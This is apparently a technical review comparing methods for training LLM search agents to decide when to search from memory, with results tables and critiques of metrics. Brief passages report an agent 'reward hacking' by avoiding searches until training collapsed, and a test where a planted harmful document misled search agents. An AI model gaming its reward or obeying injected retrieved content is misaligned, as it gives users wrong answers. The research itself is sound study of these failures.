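| Agent | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Average |
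|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher++ | 64.2 / 1.44 | 64.4 / 1.18 | 59.2 / 1.74 | 32.8 / 2.06 | 55.2 / 1.61 |
| R1-Searcher | 62.2 / 2.18 | 63.4 / 2.23 | 54.4 / 2.17 | 31.4 / 2.61 | 52.9 / 2.30 |
| Search-R1 | 62.2 / 3.12 | 50.0 / 3.71 | 56.0 / 3.25 | 26.0 / 3.61 | 48.6 / 3.42 |

R1-Searcher++ made 30% fewer searches than R1-Searcher and 53% fewer than Search-R1, and was at least as accurate as either on every test set. The reduction in searches is better supported than the gain in accuracy. The paper reports a 4.3% accuracy gain over R1-Searcher, but this is a relative figure equal to 2.3 percentage points, and just over half of it comes from Bamboogle, the smallest test set. Across all 1,625 questions, R1-Searcher++ answered 881 correctly and R1-Searcher answered 853.

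The order reverses on F1, where R1-Searcher++ averages 53.7 across the four scores and R1-Searcher averages 54.5. The printed averages, 45.3 and 45.6, don't match the columns they summarise. The training rewards may explain the reversal, since R1-Searcher trained on F1, which penalises extra words, while R1-Searcher++ could use up to ten words without penalty. Either way, the two agents are about equally accurate.

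Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group, also report similar scores in *HiPRAG*. Averaged over all seven sets, R1-Searcher++ scored 62.1%, R1-Searcher 60.6% and Search-R1 60.3%, with an answer counted as right if it contains the reference answer.

Song and colleagues also replaced Wikipedia with live Google searches, which the agents had not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini summarise the pages. On Bamboogle, R1-Searcher++ reached 76.0%, against 68.8% for R1-Searcher and 67.2% for Search-R1. On Frames, a newer set of multi-step questions, the three scored 39.0%, 38.0% and 36.0%.

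But when the agents searched online, R1-Searcher++ made almost as many searches as R1-Searcher. It averaged 1.70 on Bamboogle, compared with 1.72 for R1-Searcher, and 1.77 on Frames, compared with 1.86. Switching from Wikipedia to Google hardly changed R1-Searcher++'s average on Bamboogle but lowered R1-Searcher's from 2.17 to 1.72. This suggests that many of R1-Searcher's extra searches on Wikipedia were repeat attempts after a poor result, and that the two agents differ less in how much they rely on memory than the main results imply.

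### Removing parts of the training

Song and colleagues retrained the agent with each component removed in turn and tested each version on the two datasets not used in training. The cells again show accuracy and searches per question.

| Version | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Full R1-Searcher++ | 59.2 / 1.74 | 32.8 / 2.06 |
| No fine-tuning stage | 56.8 / 1.96 | 31.6 / 2.49 |
| No reinforcement learning | 45.6 / 0.94 | 19.4 / 1.03 |
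| No group reward | 56.8 / 1.91 | 32.4 / 2.37 |
| No memorisation loss | 57.2 / 1.84 | 29.4 / 2.09 |
| No group reward or memorisation loss | 54.4 / 1.92 | 31.2 / 2.40 |

The group reward cuts searches by 9% on Bamboogle and 13% on MuSiQue. It does not lower accuracy, and the gains of three questions out of 125 on Bamboogle and two out of 500 on MuSiQue are too small to mean much. The memorisation loss hardly changes the number of searches on new questions, as one would expect if it mainly trains the model to memorise facts about the training questions. It appears to raise accuracy on MuSiQue by 3.4 points, though it is unclear why memorising facts about other questions should help.

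The version without either component still searches less than R1-Searcher, which averaged 2.17 searches on Bamboogle and 2.61 on MuSiQue. More than half of the total reduction on Bamboogle, and nearly two-fifths on MuSiQue, therefore has other causes. The fine-tuning stage is a likely one, since removing it increases searches more than removing the group reward does. The prompt may also contribute.

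Reinforcement learning made the agent search more. The number of searches dipped at first, then climbed and levelled off, as the agent found that searching earned more reward than relying on memory. The group reward kept that rise smaller than it would otherwise have been. The rise is some evidence that the agent didn't learn to collect the bonus with lucky guesses, which would have made it search less. But the rise is only an average, and the agent could still have learned to guess on particular kinds of question.

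### Searches on right and wrong answers

Song and colleagues come closest to measuring selectivity when they split the search counts by whether the answer was right. R1-Searcher++ averaged 1.41 searches on questions it got right and 1.78 on those it got wrong. They take its low counts and high accuracy as a sign that the agent uses its internal knowledge effectively.

The gap of 0.37 searches between right and wrong answers is weak evidence that R1-Searcher++ learned from its bonus to search more when it knows less. R1-Searcher, which has no bonus for searching less, shows nearly the same gap, averaging 2.16 searches on right answers and 2.52 on wrong ones. Search-R1 averages 3.30 and 3.60. About half of the gap for R1-Searcher++ comes from the mix of question sets. MuSiQue questions take more searches and the agent usually gets them wrong, so they make up 45% of its wrong answers and only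 19% of its right ones. If the agent had searched equally often on right and wrong answers within each set, it would still have averaged 1.49 searches on right answers and 1.68 on wrong ones across all sets.

Correctness is also a poor measure of whether the model knew the answer. The agent could have given some of the right answers from memory, and others only by searching. The wrong answers include failed guesses, which lower the average, and long fruitless searches, which raise it. An agent that guessed on hard questions could have the same average of 1.78 as one that searched persistently for the answers.

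Neither version of the paper reports separate search rates for questions the model can and cannot answer from memory, so we don't know how selectively the agent searches. The averages also don't show how often it skipped searching entirely. On 2Wiki, 1.18 searches per question could mean that the agent searched once on almost every question, as three of the four IKEA agents did, or that it searched several times on some questions and not at all on others. Lin and colleagues make a similar objection in the AdaSearch paper. They list R1-Searcher++ among the works whose rewards and evaluations rely on search counts, and argue that such counts don't distinguish necessary searches from redundant ones.

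The missing measurements matter most for under-search, because the group reward penalises it only through the reward lost when an answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues showed that training against over-search alone can make under-search worse. They had a judge model check each step that their 3-billion-parameter agent took without searching. With no reward for good search decisions, 47.5% of those steps were wrong. A reward that targeted only over-search raised this to 52.7%, while one that targeted both over-search and under-search lowered it to 38.1%. Their reward scores individual steps, so the result doesn't carry over directly to R1-Searcher++, but the same check on its recalled facts would have caught the wrong date for *Miller v. California*.

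## AdaSearch: training the decision to search separately

IKEA and R1-Searcher++ both reward correct answers more when they took fewer searches, and leave the model to work out when it can safely skip one. AdaSearch (first released in December 2025 and since revised) instead prompts the model to say whether it can answer a question from memory, and rewards it for judging this correctly. Lin and colleagues also proposed a score for these judgements and used it to compare AdaSearch with IKEA's reward and two simpler ones. AdaSearch scored highest on both of the 3B models they used for the full comparison, but more than half of the answers its Qwen version chose to give from memory failed exact match.

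### Scoring the decision to search

Lin and colleagues object that search counts don't separate needed searches from unneeded ones, and that finding the right penalty takes a lot of trial and error. They add that users can't see why an agent searched or didn't, which they consider a serious problem in medicine and finance.

AdaSearch's own score treats each question as a choice between "search not needed", the positive class, and "search needed". Search is not needed if the agent can answer correctly from memory. To test this, AdaSearch checks the agent's final answer if it didn't search. If it did, AdaSearch has it answer the question again from memory and checks that answer.

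Suppose that an agent gets 100 questions and can answer 30 of them from memory:

| | Memory answer right | Memory answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent answers without searching | 20 | 20 |
| Agent searches | 10 | 50 |

*Precision* is the share of no-search decisions where the memory answer was right, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of questions answerable from memory on which the agent skipped the search, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. The *search-decision F1* combines the two:

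F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57%

This F1 is unrelated to the F1 that measures overlapping words in answers. The agent searches on 71% of the questions it can't answer without searching and 33% of those it can, so its selectivity is 38 percentage points.

An agent that always searches gets an F1 of zero. When Lin and colleagues tested the published 7B base version of Search-R1, it searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. They also tested a model trained without a search engine, which answered 27.6% of the questions correctly. They report its F1 as 27.6, but that is its precision. Its recall is 100%, so its F1 should be 43.3.

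This slip matters because an agent that cannot tell which questions it can answer gets its highest F1 by never searching. If an agent can answer a share p of the questions without searching, and skips the search on a random share q, its precision is p and its recall is q. Its F1 is then 2pq/(p + q), which is highest when q is 1. An agent can therefore score an F1 of 40 without being selective about when it searches, so F1 scores are best compared with the score for never searching.

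The F1 also rises with the number of questions a model can answer from memory. If the agent in the example knew the answers to 60 of the 100 questions and skipped searches at the same rates, its F1 would be 72% instead of 57%. Lin and colleagues therefore compare scores only between agents trained from the same base model. The comparison may still favour AdaSearch, because training changes what an agent can answer from memory. AdaSearch trains agents on the same prompt that Lin and colleagues use to obtain the memory answers, while training with the other rewards does not include that prompt.

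### The two training stages

The first stage teaches the model to answer questions both with and without search. For each training question, the model makes ten attempts with a prompt to answer from memory and five with a prompt that lets it search up to three times. The reward depends only on exact match.

GRPO compares each attempt only with others made under the same prompt, so successful searches don't train the model out of answering from memory, as they do in Search-R1. After this stage, the model answered from memory as well as a model trained only to do that, and answered with search as well as Search-R1.

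The second stage trains the decision itself:

1. The model from the first stage answers each training question several times from memory.
2. The training code calculates the *solve rate*, the share of these answers that contain a reference answer.
3. It labels the question "yes" if the solve rate is at least 0.5 and "no" if it is lower.
4. The model sees the question under a third prompt, reasons about whether it knows enough to answer, and ends with "yes" or "no".
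5. It earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not.

When someone uses the trained agent, the model first says "yes" or "no" to whether it knows the answer. The software then gives it the question again, with the memory prompt after a "yes" or the search prompt after a "no". The software doesn't pass on the reasoning behind the verdict, so after a "yes" the model has to recall the answer again.

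An agent trained with AdaSearch was asked which designer is famous for red-soled footwear. It judged that it knew the answer and correctly named Christian Louboutin from memory. When asked which Lincolnshire village gives its name to the civil parish containing Southrey, it judged that it didn't know, searched once and found the answer, Bardney. An agent trained with a simple penalty on searches answered both questions from memory and got both wrong, naming Alexander McQueen and "Little Sleaford".

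AdaSearch makes this decision once, for the whole question. On the Citibank question, an agent that knows who was president in 1812 but not when the bank was founded should say "no". Its reward then does nothing to discourage it from looking up the president as well. *From Search to Decision* (2026) defines adaptive control of search as a decision made after each new observation, such as whether to continue, rephrase the query or stop. *MetaRAG* (2026) comes closer to that by asking the model a similar yes-or-no question with its earlier queries and results attached, so the model's reply can change as evidence comes in.

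### Comparison with three other rewards

Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with three rewards that score the answer and the searches together:

- **Naive shaping** gives a right answer 1 minus 0.05 for each search, and a wrong answer 0.
- **Decision shaping** gives 1 for a right answer. It adds 0.5 if the agent searched on a question with a solve rate below 0.5, or didn't search on one with a higher solve rate, even if the answer was wrong.
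- **IKEA's reward** gives right answers a bonus that shrinks with each search, and wrong answers 0.05 if the agent searched.

Every agent trained on the same 8,192 questions from NQ and HotpotQA, half of which the base model could usually answer from memory. The rivals made 15 attempts per question, to match the computing power used in AdaSearch's first stage. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged over the seven question sets except for the search counts, which are averages over all questions:

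| Agent | EM | F1 | Precision | Recall | Selectivity | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 | 0.1 | – | – | 0 | 1.64 |
| Naive shaping | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.1 | 76.8 | 39 | 0.77 |
| Decision shaping | 34.1 | 51.3 | 42.0 | 70.3 | 48 | 1.00 |
| IKEA's reward | 35.3 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 59.5 | 41 | 0.88 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53 | 1.08 |

The order is much the same for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

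| Agent | EM | F1 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 40.7 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Naive shaping | 36.2 | 53.4 | 40 |
| Decision shaping | 36.6 | 55.8 | 47 |
| IKEA's reward | 37.5 | 57.0 | 47 |
| AdaSearch | 39.0 | 60.6 | 54 |

The selectivity columns show twice the balanced accuracy from the paper's appendix, minus 100. Balanced accuracy averages how often the agent skips the search on known questions and how often it searches on unknown ones. AdaSearch has the highest balanced accuracy on both models, 76.3% on Qwen and 76.9% on Llama. Because this measure weights known and unknown questions equally, however many there are of each, AdaSearch's lead can't come only from knowing more answers.

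Some of this selectivity could reflect differences between the question sets, such as searching less on TriviaQA than on MuSiQue, but the F1 scores for each set suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. With the formula applied correctly, a 3B model that never searches averages about 36 with Qwen and 44 with Llama. AdaSearch beats that baseline on all seven sets with both models, and the gap is widest on PopQA with Qwen, at 58.8 against about 30. AdaSearch therefore appears to distinguish known from unknown questions within a set, although its lead over the other rewards is much smaller than its lead over Search-R1, which scores nearly zero.

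AdaSearch is less accurate than Search-R1, by 2.1 points with Qwen and 1.7 with Llama. With Qwen, the largest drop is on NQ, from 42.7% to 37.9%, while accuracy on 2Wiki rises slightly. But the Qwen agent makes 34% fewer searches and takes 20% less time per question, even with the extra reasoning step. At Google's price of $5 per thousand queries, searches for the whole test would cost about $279 instead of $424.

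### Wrong answers from memory

Naive shaping has the highest recall on Qwen, 76.8%, because it skips searches so often. When it skips a search, its answer is wrong 64% of the time. AdaSearch's recall is eight points lower and its precision is nine points higher, at 45.1%, but 55% of its answers from memory are still wrong.

The true error rate is probably somewhat lower. Exact match rejects a right answer that has an extra word, whereas the labels in the second training stage accept any answer that contains the reference. The mix of questions also changes between training and testing. Half of the training questions were ones the base model could usually answer from memory, but even after training without a search engine, the Qwen model gets only 23.1% of the test questions right. An agent that has learned to expect about as many known questions as unknown ones will say "yes" too often on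 such a test.

Larger and newer models may be better than these 3B ones at judging when to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports higher answer quality on prompts where agents chose not to search than on those where they searched, and concludes that models are quite good at judging when memory is enough. The prompts answered without search could also have been easier. *CIVI* (2026) tested ten models on questions about civic information. Of the seven that skipped search often enough for a comparison, six did so selectively.

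### Retesting IKEA

The comparison tests a version of IKEA's reward, not the original agent. Lin and colleagues used a different prompt, with an instruction to make every search count, and sorted the training questions differently. They said they followed the original paper in setting the largest bonus for a right answer at 0.2, but Huang and colleagues used 0.6.

AdaSearch first trained the 3B Qwen model with the learning rate and schedule from the original IKEA experiments. This agent had a recall of 8.0%, so it searched on about 92% of the questions it could have answered from memory. That fits the behavior of Huang and colleagues' own 3B agents, which tended to search once per question.

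Lin and colleagues concluded that the original settings had left the agent undertrained. They doubled the learning rate, had it reach its full value much earlier, and made six passes over the questions instead of about four. F1 rose from 12.4 to 47.6 and accuracy from 32.3% to 35.3%. Recall rose to 59.5%, though the paper's main comparison gives 53.4%. So at least for this model, IKEA's formula doesn't have to make the agent always search once.

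With the smaller bonus, IKEA's reward is also nearly the same as naive shaping. Each search lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.067 under IKEA and by 0.05 under naive shaping. The main remaining difference is that IKEA gives a reward of 0.05 for a wrong answer after a search. This seems to protect against guessing. On Qwen, the agent with this extra reward has a precision of 45.0%, against 36.1% without it, and is two points more accurate. Huang and colleagues found that removing the same reward made their 3B agent more selective, but that agent was trained with the settings that Lin and colleagues found inadequate.

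### Changing the settings

Each method has a setting that controls how often the agent searches. In AdaSearch, it is the solve rate a question needs to get a "yes" label. In decision shaping, it is the bonus for the right decision, and in naive shaping, it is the penalty for each search. The results below are all for the Qwen model.

| Agent | Setting | EM | F1 | Precision | Recall | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
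| AdaSearch | threshold 0.1 | 35.8 | 53.8 | 44.5 | 69.3 | 0.99 |
| AdaSearch | threshold 0.5 | 36.0 | 54.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 1.08 |
| AdaSearch | threshold 0.7 | 36.2 | 53.2 | 48.9 | 59.6 | 1.12 |
| AdaSearch | threshold 0.9 | 36.8 | 46.2 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 1.21 |
| Decision shaping | bonus 0.1 | 36.2 | 49.5 | 44.7 | 57.5 | 1.12 |
| Decision shaping | bonus 1.0 | 33.8 | 52.5 | 41.6 | 76.4 | 0.98 |
| Naive shaping | penalty 0.05 | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.1 | 76.8 | 0.77 |
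| Naive shaping | penalty 0.25 | 32.1 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 85.6 | 0.67 |

Decision shaping with a bonus of 0.1 is as accurate as AdaSearch with a threshold of 0.7 and makes the same number of searches, but AdaSearch's precision is 4.2 points higher and its recall 2.1 points higher. This is a fairer comparison than the main one, which used a bonus of 0.5. It suggests that training the decision separately improves the decision, but that most of AdaSearch's lead in accuracy over decision shaping came from the choice of settings.

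The agent with the highest F1 is not the most accurate one. Raising AdaSearch's threshold to 0.9 gives its best accuracy and precision but by far its lowest F1. For naive shaping, a heavier penalty raises F1 and lowers accuracy. F1 treats a wrong guess and a needless search as equally bad, though most users would presumably mind the wrong guess more. Someone who wanted few wrong answers from memory would choose the 0.9 threshold, at which the agent still makes 26% fewer searches than Search-R1.

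Making the penalty in naive shaping five times as large reduces searches by only 13%, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division probably also explains why IKEA's small reward for trying a search has a disproportionately large effect.

Lin and colleagues also varied how they trained the decision. Estimating each solve rate from a single answer gave an accuracy of 35.1% and an F1 of 52.1, almost as good as using several answers. A version that trained answering and deciding together, with fresh labels at every step, did worse on both measures with both models. They trained another version to imitate the labels, without reasoning or reinforcement learning. It was slightly more accurate than AdaSearch with Qwen but worse on both measures with Llama. Its F1 fell furthest behind on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, two sets not used in training.

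With a 7B Qwen model, AdaSearch beat naive shaping by 2.1 points in accuracy and 4.2 in F1. When the 3B Qwen agents answered the test questions three more times with some randomness, AdaSearch kept its lead in F1, averaging 53.6 against 51.5 for decision shaping. It had nearly the same accuracy as IKEA's reward, 35.2% against 35.0%. These repeats used the same trained agents, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

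### Mistakes and unanswerable questions

The paper's error analysis consists of a few examples, without counts of how common each kind of error is. In one, the agent was asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, which is by Mary Elizabeth Braddon. It falsely recalled a Mrs. Wilkie Collins, said "yes" and gave that name as its answer. Reasoning about its knowledge didn't help, because the agent had no sign that the memory was false.

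Lin and colleagues present another example as over-search. Asked for the occupation of Javier Alva Orlandini, the agent wrote that it knew nothing about him and looked him up. When made to answer from memory, it called him a Mexican politician and answered "politician", which matches the reference. But he was Peruvian, and the agent had written that it was unsure. Searching was reasonable, and it is scored as a mistake only because the guess was lucky.

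In a third case, the agent didn't know who directed *Panic 5 Bravo* and correctly decided to search, but the search led it to a different film called *Panic*, and it gave that director's year of birth.

AdaSearch's written reasoning is meant to show users why it searched. Lin and colleagues had a language model check whether each agent's output contained an explicit judgement of the agent's own knowledge. They first removed the yes-or-no tags so that these couldn't reveal the answer. AdaSearch's outputs passed 40% of the time, only 4.2 percentage points more often than the next best agent's.

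AdaSearch also tests agents on questions that nobody can answer, from a collection called CoCoNot, and counts searching as the right decision. The agent trained with AdaSearch searched on all of them, compared with 97.0% for IKEA's reward, 83.6% for decision shaping and 43.3% for naive shaping. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 67 questions, in which case AdaSearch and IKEA's reward differ by two questions. Naive shaping's result is the most informative, because its agent tried to answer more than half of the questions from memory.

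A high score on this test is less impressive, because Search-R1 gets 98.5% by searching almost every time. It is also debatable whether an agent should search on such questions. Xie and colleagues define over-search as searching when it doesn't improve the response, and they found that access to search made models less likely to say that a question had no answer. The CoCoNot test doesn't measure what the agents said after searching.

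In a separate safety test, Lin and colleagues placed a harmful document at the top of the first search results. It misled Search-R1 on 91.7% of the questions and AdaSearch on 76.7%. Search-R1 searched on 97% of the questions and AdaSearch on 80%, so if the document could mislead only an agent that searched, it misled each of them in about 95% of the cases where they searched. AdaSearch was safer because it searched less often, and it was no better at recognising a bad source.

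## SAAS and AKBE: comparing attempts with and without search

AdaSearch determines just once, between its two training stages, which questions its model can answer from memory. Tang and colleagues argue that this knowledge boundary changes as the agent trains, so SAAS estimates it again at every step. The current model attempts each question several times with a search engine and several times without, and the reward penalises searches according to how well the two groups of attempts did. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes AKBE, a method that makes a similar comparison but uses it to choose attempts for the model to imitate.

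SAAS roughly halves the number of searches but slightly lowers accuracy, while AKBE reduces searches by less and slightly raises accuracy. Neither paper measures under-search. The labels in SAAS affect its reward much less than one would expect.

### A moving boundary and a fixed penalty

Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions a model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. SAAS goes through its training questions only once, so the model is probably getting better at recalling and phrasing what it already knows rather than memorising answers. Chen and colleagues found a smaller shift in a 7B model. Between the first 40 steps and steps 201 to 240, the share of questions it could answer both with and without search rose by 4.2 percentage points, and the share it could answer neither way fell by 5.8.

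Tang and colleagues also trained an agent with a fixed penalty on searches. It was less accurate than an agent trained on outcome reward alone, and its training collapsed around step 250 as the number of searches fell sharply. They call this reward hacking because the agent raised its reward by avoiding searches whether or not it needed them.

The size of the penalty isn't reported, nor is whether it also applied to wrong answers. The second omission could matter a great deal, because if the penalty did apply, searching would reduce the agent's reward on every question it got wrong anyway. Naive shaping, which penalises searches only in right answers, lowered accuracy by several points but still produced a working agent with a penalty of 0.25 per search, so a fixed penalty doesn't always lead to collapse.

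### Labels and penalties

For each training question, SAAS works as follows:

1. The current model makes eight attempts. Four may use up to five searches each, and four have search disabled.
2. The training code counts the right answers in each group.
3. It labels the question *NoSearch* if at least two of the four attempts without search are right.
4. It labels the question *NeedSearch* if none of those four is right but at least one attempt with search is.
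5. It leaves the question *Undetermined* if exactly one attempt without search is right, or if all eight attempts fail.

The reward for each attempt is the F1 score of its answer minus any penalty for searching. On NoSearch questions, the penalty is 0.05 per search. On NeedSearch questions, it is 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. Undetermined questions have no penalty.

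Two safeguards are meant to stop the agent from giving up on search. The penalty applies only to attempts whose answer is fully correct, with an F1 of 1. The agent also trains on F1 alone at first, and the penalty begins when its accuracy on validation questions stops improving.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the Citibank question with search allowed. The label depends on the other four attempts, made without search. The question is NoSearch if three of them name James Madison, Undetermined if one does, and NeedSearch if none does. The table shows the reward under each label, with the advantage in brackets.

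| Attempt | Searches | NoSearch | NeedSearch | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the year, recalls the president | 1 | 0.95 (+0.85) | 1.00 (+0.82) | 1.00 (+0.58) |
| Looks up the year, then the president | 2 | 0.90 (+0.57) | 0.95 (+0.57) | 1.00 (+0.58) |
| Looks up the year, the president, and the year again | 3 | 0.85 (+0.28) | 0.90 (+0.32) | 1.00 (+0.58) |
| Guesses 1818 and answers James Monroe | 0 | 0.50 (−1.70) | 0.50 (−1.70) | 0.50 (−1.73) |

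(The wrong answer still earns 0.5 because "James Monroe" shares one of its two words with "James Madison".)

The advantages in the two columns are almost the same, although Tang and colleagues intend the first two labels to work very differently, with "zero tolerance" for searches on questions the model knows and no penalty for necessary searches on the rest. For right answers, the two penalties differ by 0.05 times the smallest number of searches, which is the same amount for every right attempt at a question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the difference disappears if all four attempts are right. If some are wrong, the difference only slightly changes the gap between right and wrong answers.

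In effect, SAAS penalizes every search in a correct attempt unless the question is Undetermined. The agent can't learn from the labels to search only when it doesn't know the answer. As with IKEA, it has to learn this from whether its attempts without search are correct. As in R1-Searcher++, one lucky guess without search sets the minimum number of searches to zero, so even the first search on a NeedSearch question lowers the reward by 0.05.

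The attempts with search disabled give little direct help either, because GRPO compares them only with one another. If all four attempts with search allowed use it once and answer correctly, they earn equal rewards, so the agent has no incentive to skip the search. Training on the attempts without search may still help indirectly by making the model better at answering from memory.

### Fewer searches, at some cost on multi-hop questions

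The table below gives average accuracy over the seven question sets, as judged by GPT-4, and average searches per question. The last column shows how often each 7B agent searched on questions it could have answered from memory. HiPRAG, which rewards individual search decisions, was the strongest published baseline.

| Agent | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches | Searched on known questions, 7B |
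|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| Imitation of right attempts | 40.6 | 1.63 | 45.7 | 1.56 | 52.5% |
| HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 | 100% |
| Outcome reward only | 46.5 | 2.26 | 50.2 | 2.94 | 100% |
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 | 45.9% |

SAAS scores 2.2 points higher than HiPRAG at 3B and 1.1 points lower at 7B, with far fewer searches at both sizes. On NQ, HiPRAG scores much higher than SAAS, with 52.5% against 43.6% at 3B and 56.0% against 47.8% at 7B.

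The agent trained on outcome reward alone is a better comparison, because Tang and colleagues trained it themselves as a matched baseline. It is the most accurate agent at both sizes. SAAS is 0.7 points less accurate at 3B and 1.5 points less accurate at 7B, but it makes 50% and 67% fewer searches. On a third model, Qwen3-4B, it is 0.8 points less accurate and makes 43% fewer searches.

For the 7B model, almost all of the loss is on multi-hop questions. Accuracy falls from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA, from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2Wiki and from 25.3% to 22.6% on MuSiQue, but by at most 0.6 points on any single-hop dataset. The agent evidently dropped some useful searches when its average number of searches fell from 3.02 to 0.96 on HotpotQA and from 3.63 to 1.30 on MuSiQue.

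The 7B agent still searches on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, and the 3B agent on 60.6%. For the 7B agent, the figure ranges from 29.4% on TriviaQA, where the base model knows most answers, to 78.0% on MuSiQue, where it knows few. An agent that decided whether to search partly by the type of question would show this pattern. Plain imitation produces most of the 7B agent's reduction in unnecessary searches. For that baseline, Tang and colleagues had the model attempt each training question once with search and once without, then fine-tuned it on the correct attempts. The resulting agent searched on 52.5% of the questions it could answer from memory.

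In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) got a much smaller reduction when they trained their own version of SAAS four times as a baseline for a rival method. On NQ, the 7B agent averaged 2.05 searches per question, against 0.74 in the original paper. That was a third fewer than the 3.09 averaged by their version of Search-R1, but only slightly fewer than the 2.17 averaged by the untrained model when prompted to search. SAAS was also more accurate than Search-R1, with an exact match of 48.6% against 41.7%. Cheng and colleagues changed the training schedule and allowed at most four rounds, so this is not an exact replication. Still, an agent that averages two searches on single-hop questions probably doesn't skip searching often.

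Their version of Search-R1 also added a bonus of 0.5 for right answers given without search, so those answers received 1.5 times the reward of an ordinary right answer. But it searched more than any other 7B agent in the comparison. A bonus can reinforce answering from memory only if the agent sometimes tries it.

### What prevents the collapse

Tang and colleagues retrained the 3B agent with parts of the design changed. The threshold is how many correct answers without search a question needs to be labeled NoSearch.

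| Version | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAAS, threshold 2 | 45.8 | 1.13 |
| Penalties from the start | 40.9 | 0.95 |
| Labels fixed before training | 42.8 | 1.07 |
| Threshold 1 | 43.1 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 3 | 43.7 | about the same |
| Threshold 4 | 43.0 | about the same |

Starting the penalties immediately does the most damage because, according to Tang and colleagues, the agent learns to avoid searching before it has learned to search well. In the full version, searches rise to about 2.0 per question in the first stage and fall below 1.0 once the penalties begin, while F1 dips only briefly.

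The version with a threshold of 1 helps test the labels because it hardly uses them. It labels a question Undetermined only when all eight attempts fail, and then no penalty could apply anyway. It therefore penalizes every search in every right answer, much like naive shaping, but only in the second stage. It scored 2.2 points higher than the version with labels and no delay. This suggests that the delay protects the agent from the effects of a fixed penalty more than the labels do.

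Tang and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 2 gives the most reliable labels and that higher thresholds make the labels less stable. But a higher threshold exempts more questions from the penalty, which should bring the agent closer to the one trained on outcome reward alone. That agent scored 46.5%, yet accuracy falls to 43.0% at higher thresholds. The paper reports a single figure for each setting, so differences of two or three points may be mostly chance. SAAS's 45.8% is also the best of four results on the test questions. With any other threshold, SAAS would have scored about the same as HiPRAG.

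The same uncertainty applies to the three points the agent lost when it was trained on fixed labels from the base model. Tang and colleagues take this loss as evidence that labels must be updated as the model changes. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with AdaSearch, where a version with fresh labels at every step did worse, although that version also trained answering and the decision to search together.

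### How often SAAS fails to search

The paper reports accuracy, search count, the share of known questions on which the agent searches, and the share of redundant search steps. None of these metrics measures under-search, and the reward penalizes it only through the lower score for a wrong answer.

The published figures for NQ imply that the SAAS agent answers at least roughly 18% of the questions it doesn't know without searching. The 7B base model answers 28.2% of NQ questions correctly without search, and the agent searches on 52.6% of the questions it knows. Those questions account for at least 0.15 of the agent's average of 0.74 searches per question. That leaves at most 0.59 for the other 71.8% of questions, or 0.82 searches each, so the agent searches on at most 82% of them.

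This also limits its selectivity on NQ to about 30 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the trained agent knows about as many answers as the base model, but the limit would be only slightly higher if it knew somewhat more. SAAS distinguishes known from unknown questions somewhat better than an agent that always searches. But on NQ it still searches on more than half of the questions whose answers it knows, and guesses on a substantial minority of the rest.

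### AKBE: imitating the best attempt

Chen and colleagues distrust rewards that depend on the number of searches. Such a reward, they argue, gives the agent something to gain from searching less on every question, including those where it needs the search. AKBE therefore leaves the outcome reward alone and adds a second training signal. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts with search and eight without, and the training code picks at most one of them as an example:

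- If only attempts with search succeed, it picks the right one with the fewest searches.
- If both kinds succeed, it picks a right attempt without search at random.
- If only attempts without search succeed, it again picks one of those, on the grounds that searching misled the model.
- If every attempt fails, it picks nothing.

The model then learns to imitate the chosen attempt. The total loss is L = L_GRPO + 0.05 × L_AKBE, where L_AKBE is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the chosen attempts. L_GRPO uses only the attempts with search.

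In one of the AKBE paper's examples, the model had to name the investor whom the founders of the Baupost Group asked to run the fund. Without search, it guessed Warren Buffett. With one search it found the correct answer, Seth Klarman, so that attempt became the example for the model to imitate. Another question was which African hip hop group made the album *Donker Mag*. In the attempt with search, the model wrote that it wasn't familiar with the album and looked it up, but in an attempt without search it recalled Die Antwoord. AKBE treats that search as redundant and has the model imitate the confident recall.

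AKBE counts a question as known if at least one of eight attempts is right. To check how often that was luck, Chen and colleagues measured how many of the known questions had exactly one right attempt. The share was 18.1% early in training and 16.7% late in training, while about two-thirds had at least four. They consider the labels reliable and add that the small weight on the imitation loss limits the effect of mistakes. Still, about one in six examples of successful recall may be a lucky guess on a question the model usually gets wrong.

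The main results below list exact match first, then searches per question. OTC-PO is an earlier method that gives right answers a higher reward when they took fewer searches. "Offline AKBE" takes its examples from an agent that has already finished training.

| Agent | 4B, multi-hop | 4B, single-hop | 7B, multi-hop | 7B, single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4 / 3.16 | 55.0 / 1.41 | 43.2 / 3.77 | 54.0 / 1.05 |
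| OTC-PO | 41.3 / 2.06 | 54.9 / 1.02 | 40.7 / 1.56 | 53.9 / 1.00 |
| Offline AKBE | 45.8 / 2.45 | 55.1 / 1.22 | 44.2 / 2.68 | 54.1 / 1.01 |
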